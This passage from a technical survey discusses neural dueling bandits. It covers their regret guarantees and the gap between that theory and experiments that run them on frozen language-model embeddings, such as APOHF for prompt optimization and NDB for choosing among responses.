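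Sun and Raskutti use this to explain why a few passes are enough. They prove that, with the best stopping time, the average squared error after n examples falls at least as fast as 1/√n. If a learner achieved this rate on its own comparisons, MinMaxDB's proof would give a regret of order T^(3/4), the same as in the norm-based calculation. But their stopping rule depends on the noise level and the kernel's eigenvalues, and nobody seems to have proved a regret bound for a dueling bandit that stops training early.

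### Methods that run on language-model embeddings

Several researchers avoid the difficulties of fine-tuning by running neural dueling bandits on fixed embeddings. In *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (2024), the arms are candidate prompts, and a user compares the outputs they produce. The algorithm, APOHF, trains a small network to predict a prompt's score from its embedding. It picks the two prompts to compare by much the same rule as NDB-UCB.

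The experiments tested APOHF on instructions for language models, prompts for image generators, and the choice among responses. They compared it with random search, a linear dueling bandit and DoubleTS, a form of Thompson sampling that had done best in earlier work on choosing responses. DoubleTS estimates uncertainty by training ten networks in every round, whereas APOHF trains one. The paper reports that APOHF finds good prompts with few comparisons.

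Verma and colleagues tested NDB on choosing among responses. ChatGPT generated 50 responses to each prompt, and Sentence-BERT, a small language model, turned each response, together with its prompt, into a vector. A reward model trained on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers served as the rater. NDB-UCB and NDB-TS chose responses with higher average rewards than two linear methods and random choice did, and NDB-UCB did best.

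If all methods are given the same prompts and responses, any increase in total reward lowers two-arm regret by the same amount. The test therefore supports NDB's selection rule, but only against weaker alternatives that use the same embeddings or none. It does not include a fine-tuned reward model, so it cannot show how much reward is lost by keeping the embeddings fixed. The theorem does not cover the test, because the network is too narrow and the simulated rewards are not restricted to between −1 and 1.

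The prompt-optimization tests by Wang and colleagues satisfy one assumption that reward models often violate. Their rewards are accuracies between 0 and 1, so κ is at most about 5.1. But a small κ does not make it easy to learn from comparisons between prompts with similar accuracy. If the simulated rater applies the BTL formula directly to the accuracies, a prompt with 90% accuracy beats one with 80% only 52.5% of the time.

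These tests violate a different assumption, because the same 500 prompts are available in every round and NDB's theorem does not allow repeated inputs. A kernel matrix with one row for each of the 500 prompts should be a simple fix, since the proof only requires weights that reproduce the reward of each distinct prompt. The width condition still cannot be met.

A linear head on frozen embeddings avoids all the computational problems. With 4,096 features, the matrix V has about 17 million entries and fits easily in memory. The penalized log loss has a single minimum that standard methods can find to any desired accuracy, and the confidence set is an explicit ellipsoid. A developer could run MaxInP or VACDB on such embeddings essentially as their theorems describe, but would still have to assume without proof that the BTL model describes the raters and that their rewards are linear in the embeddings.
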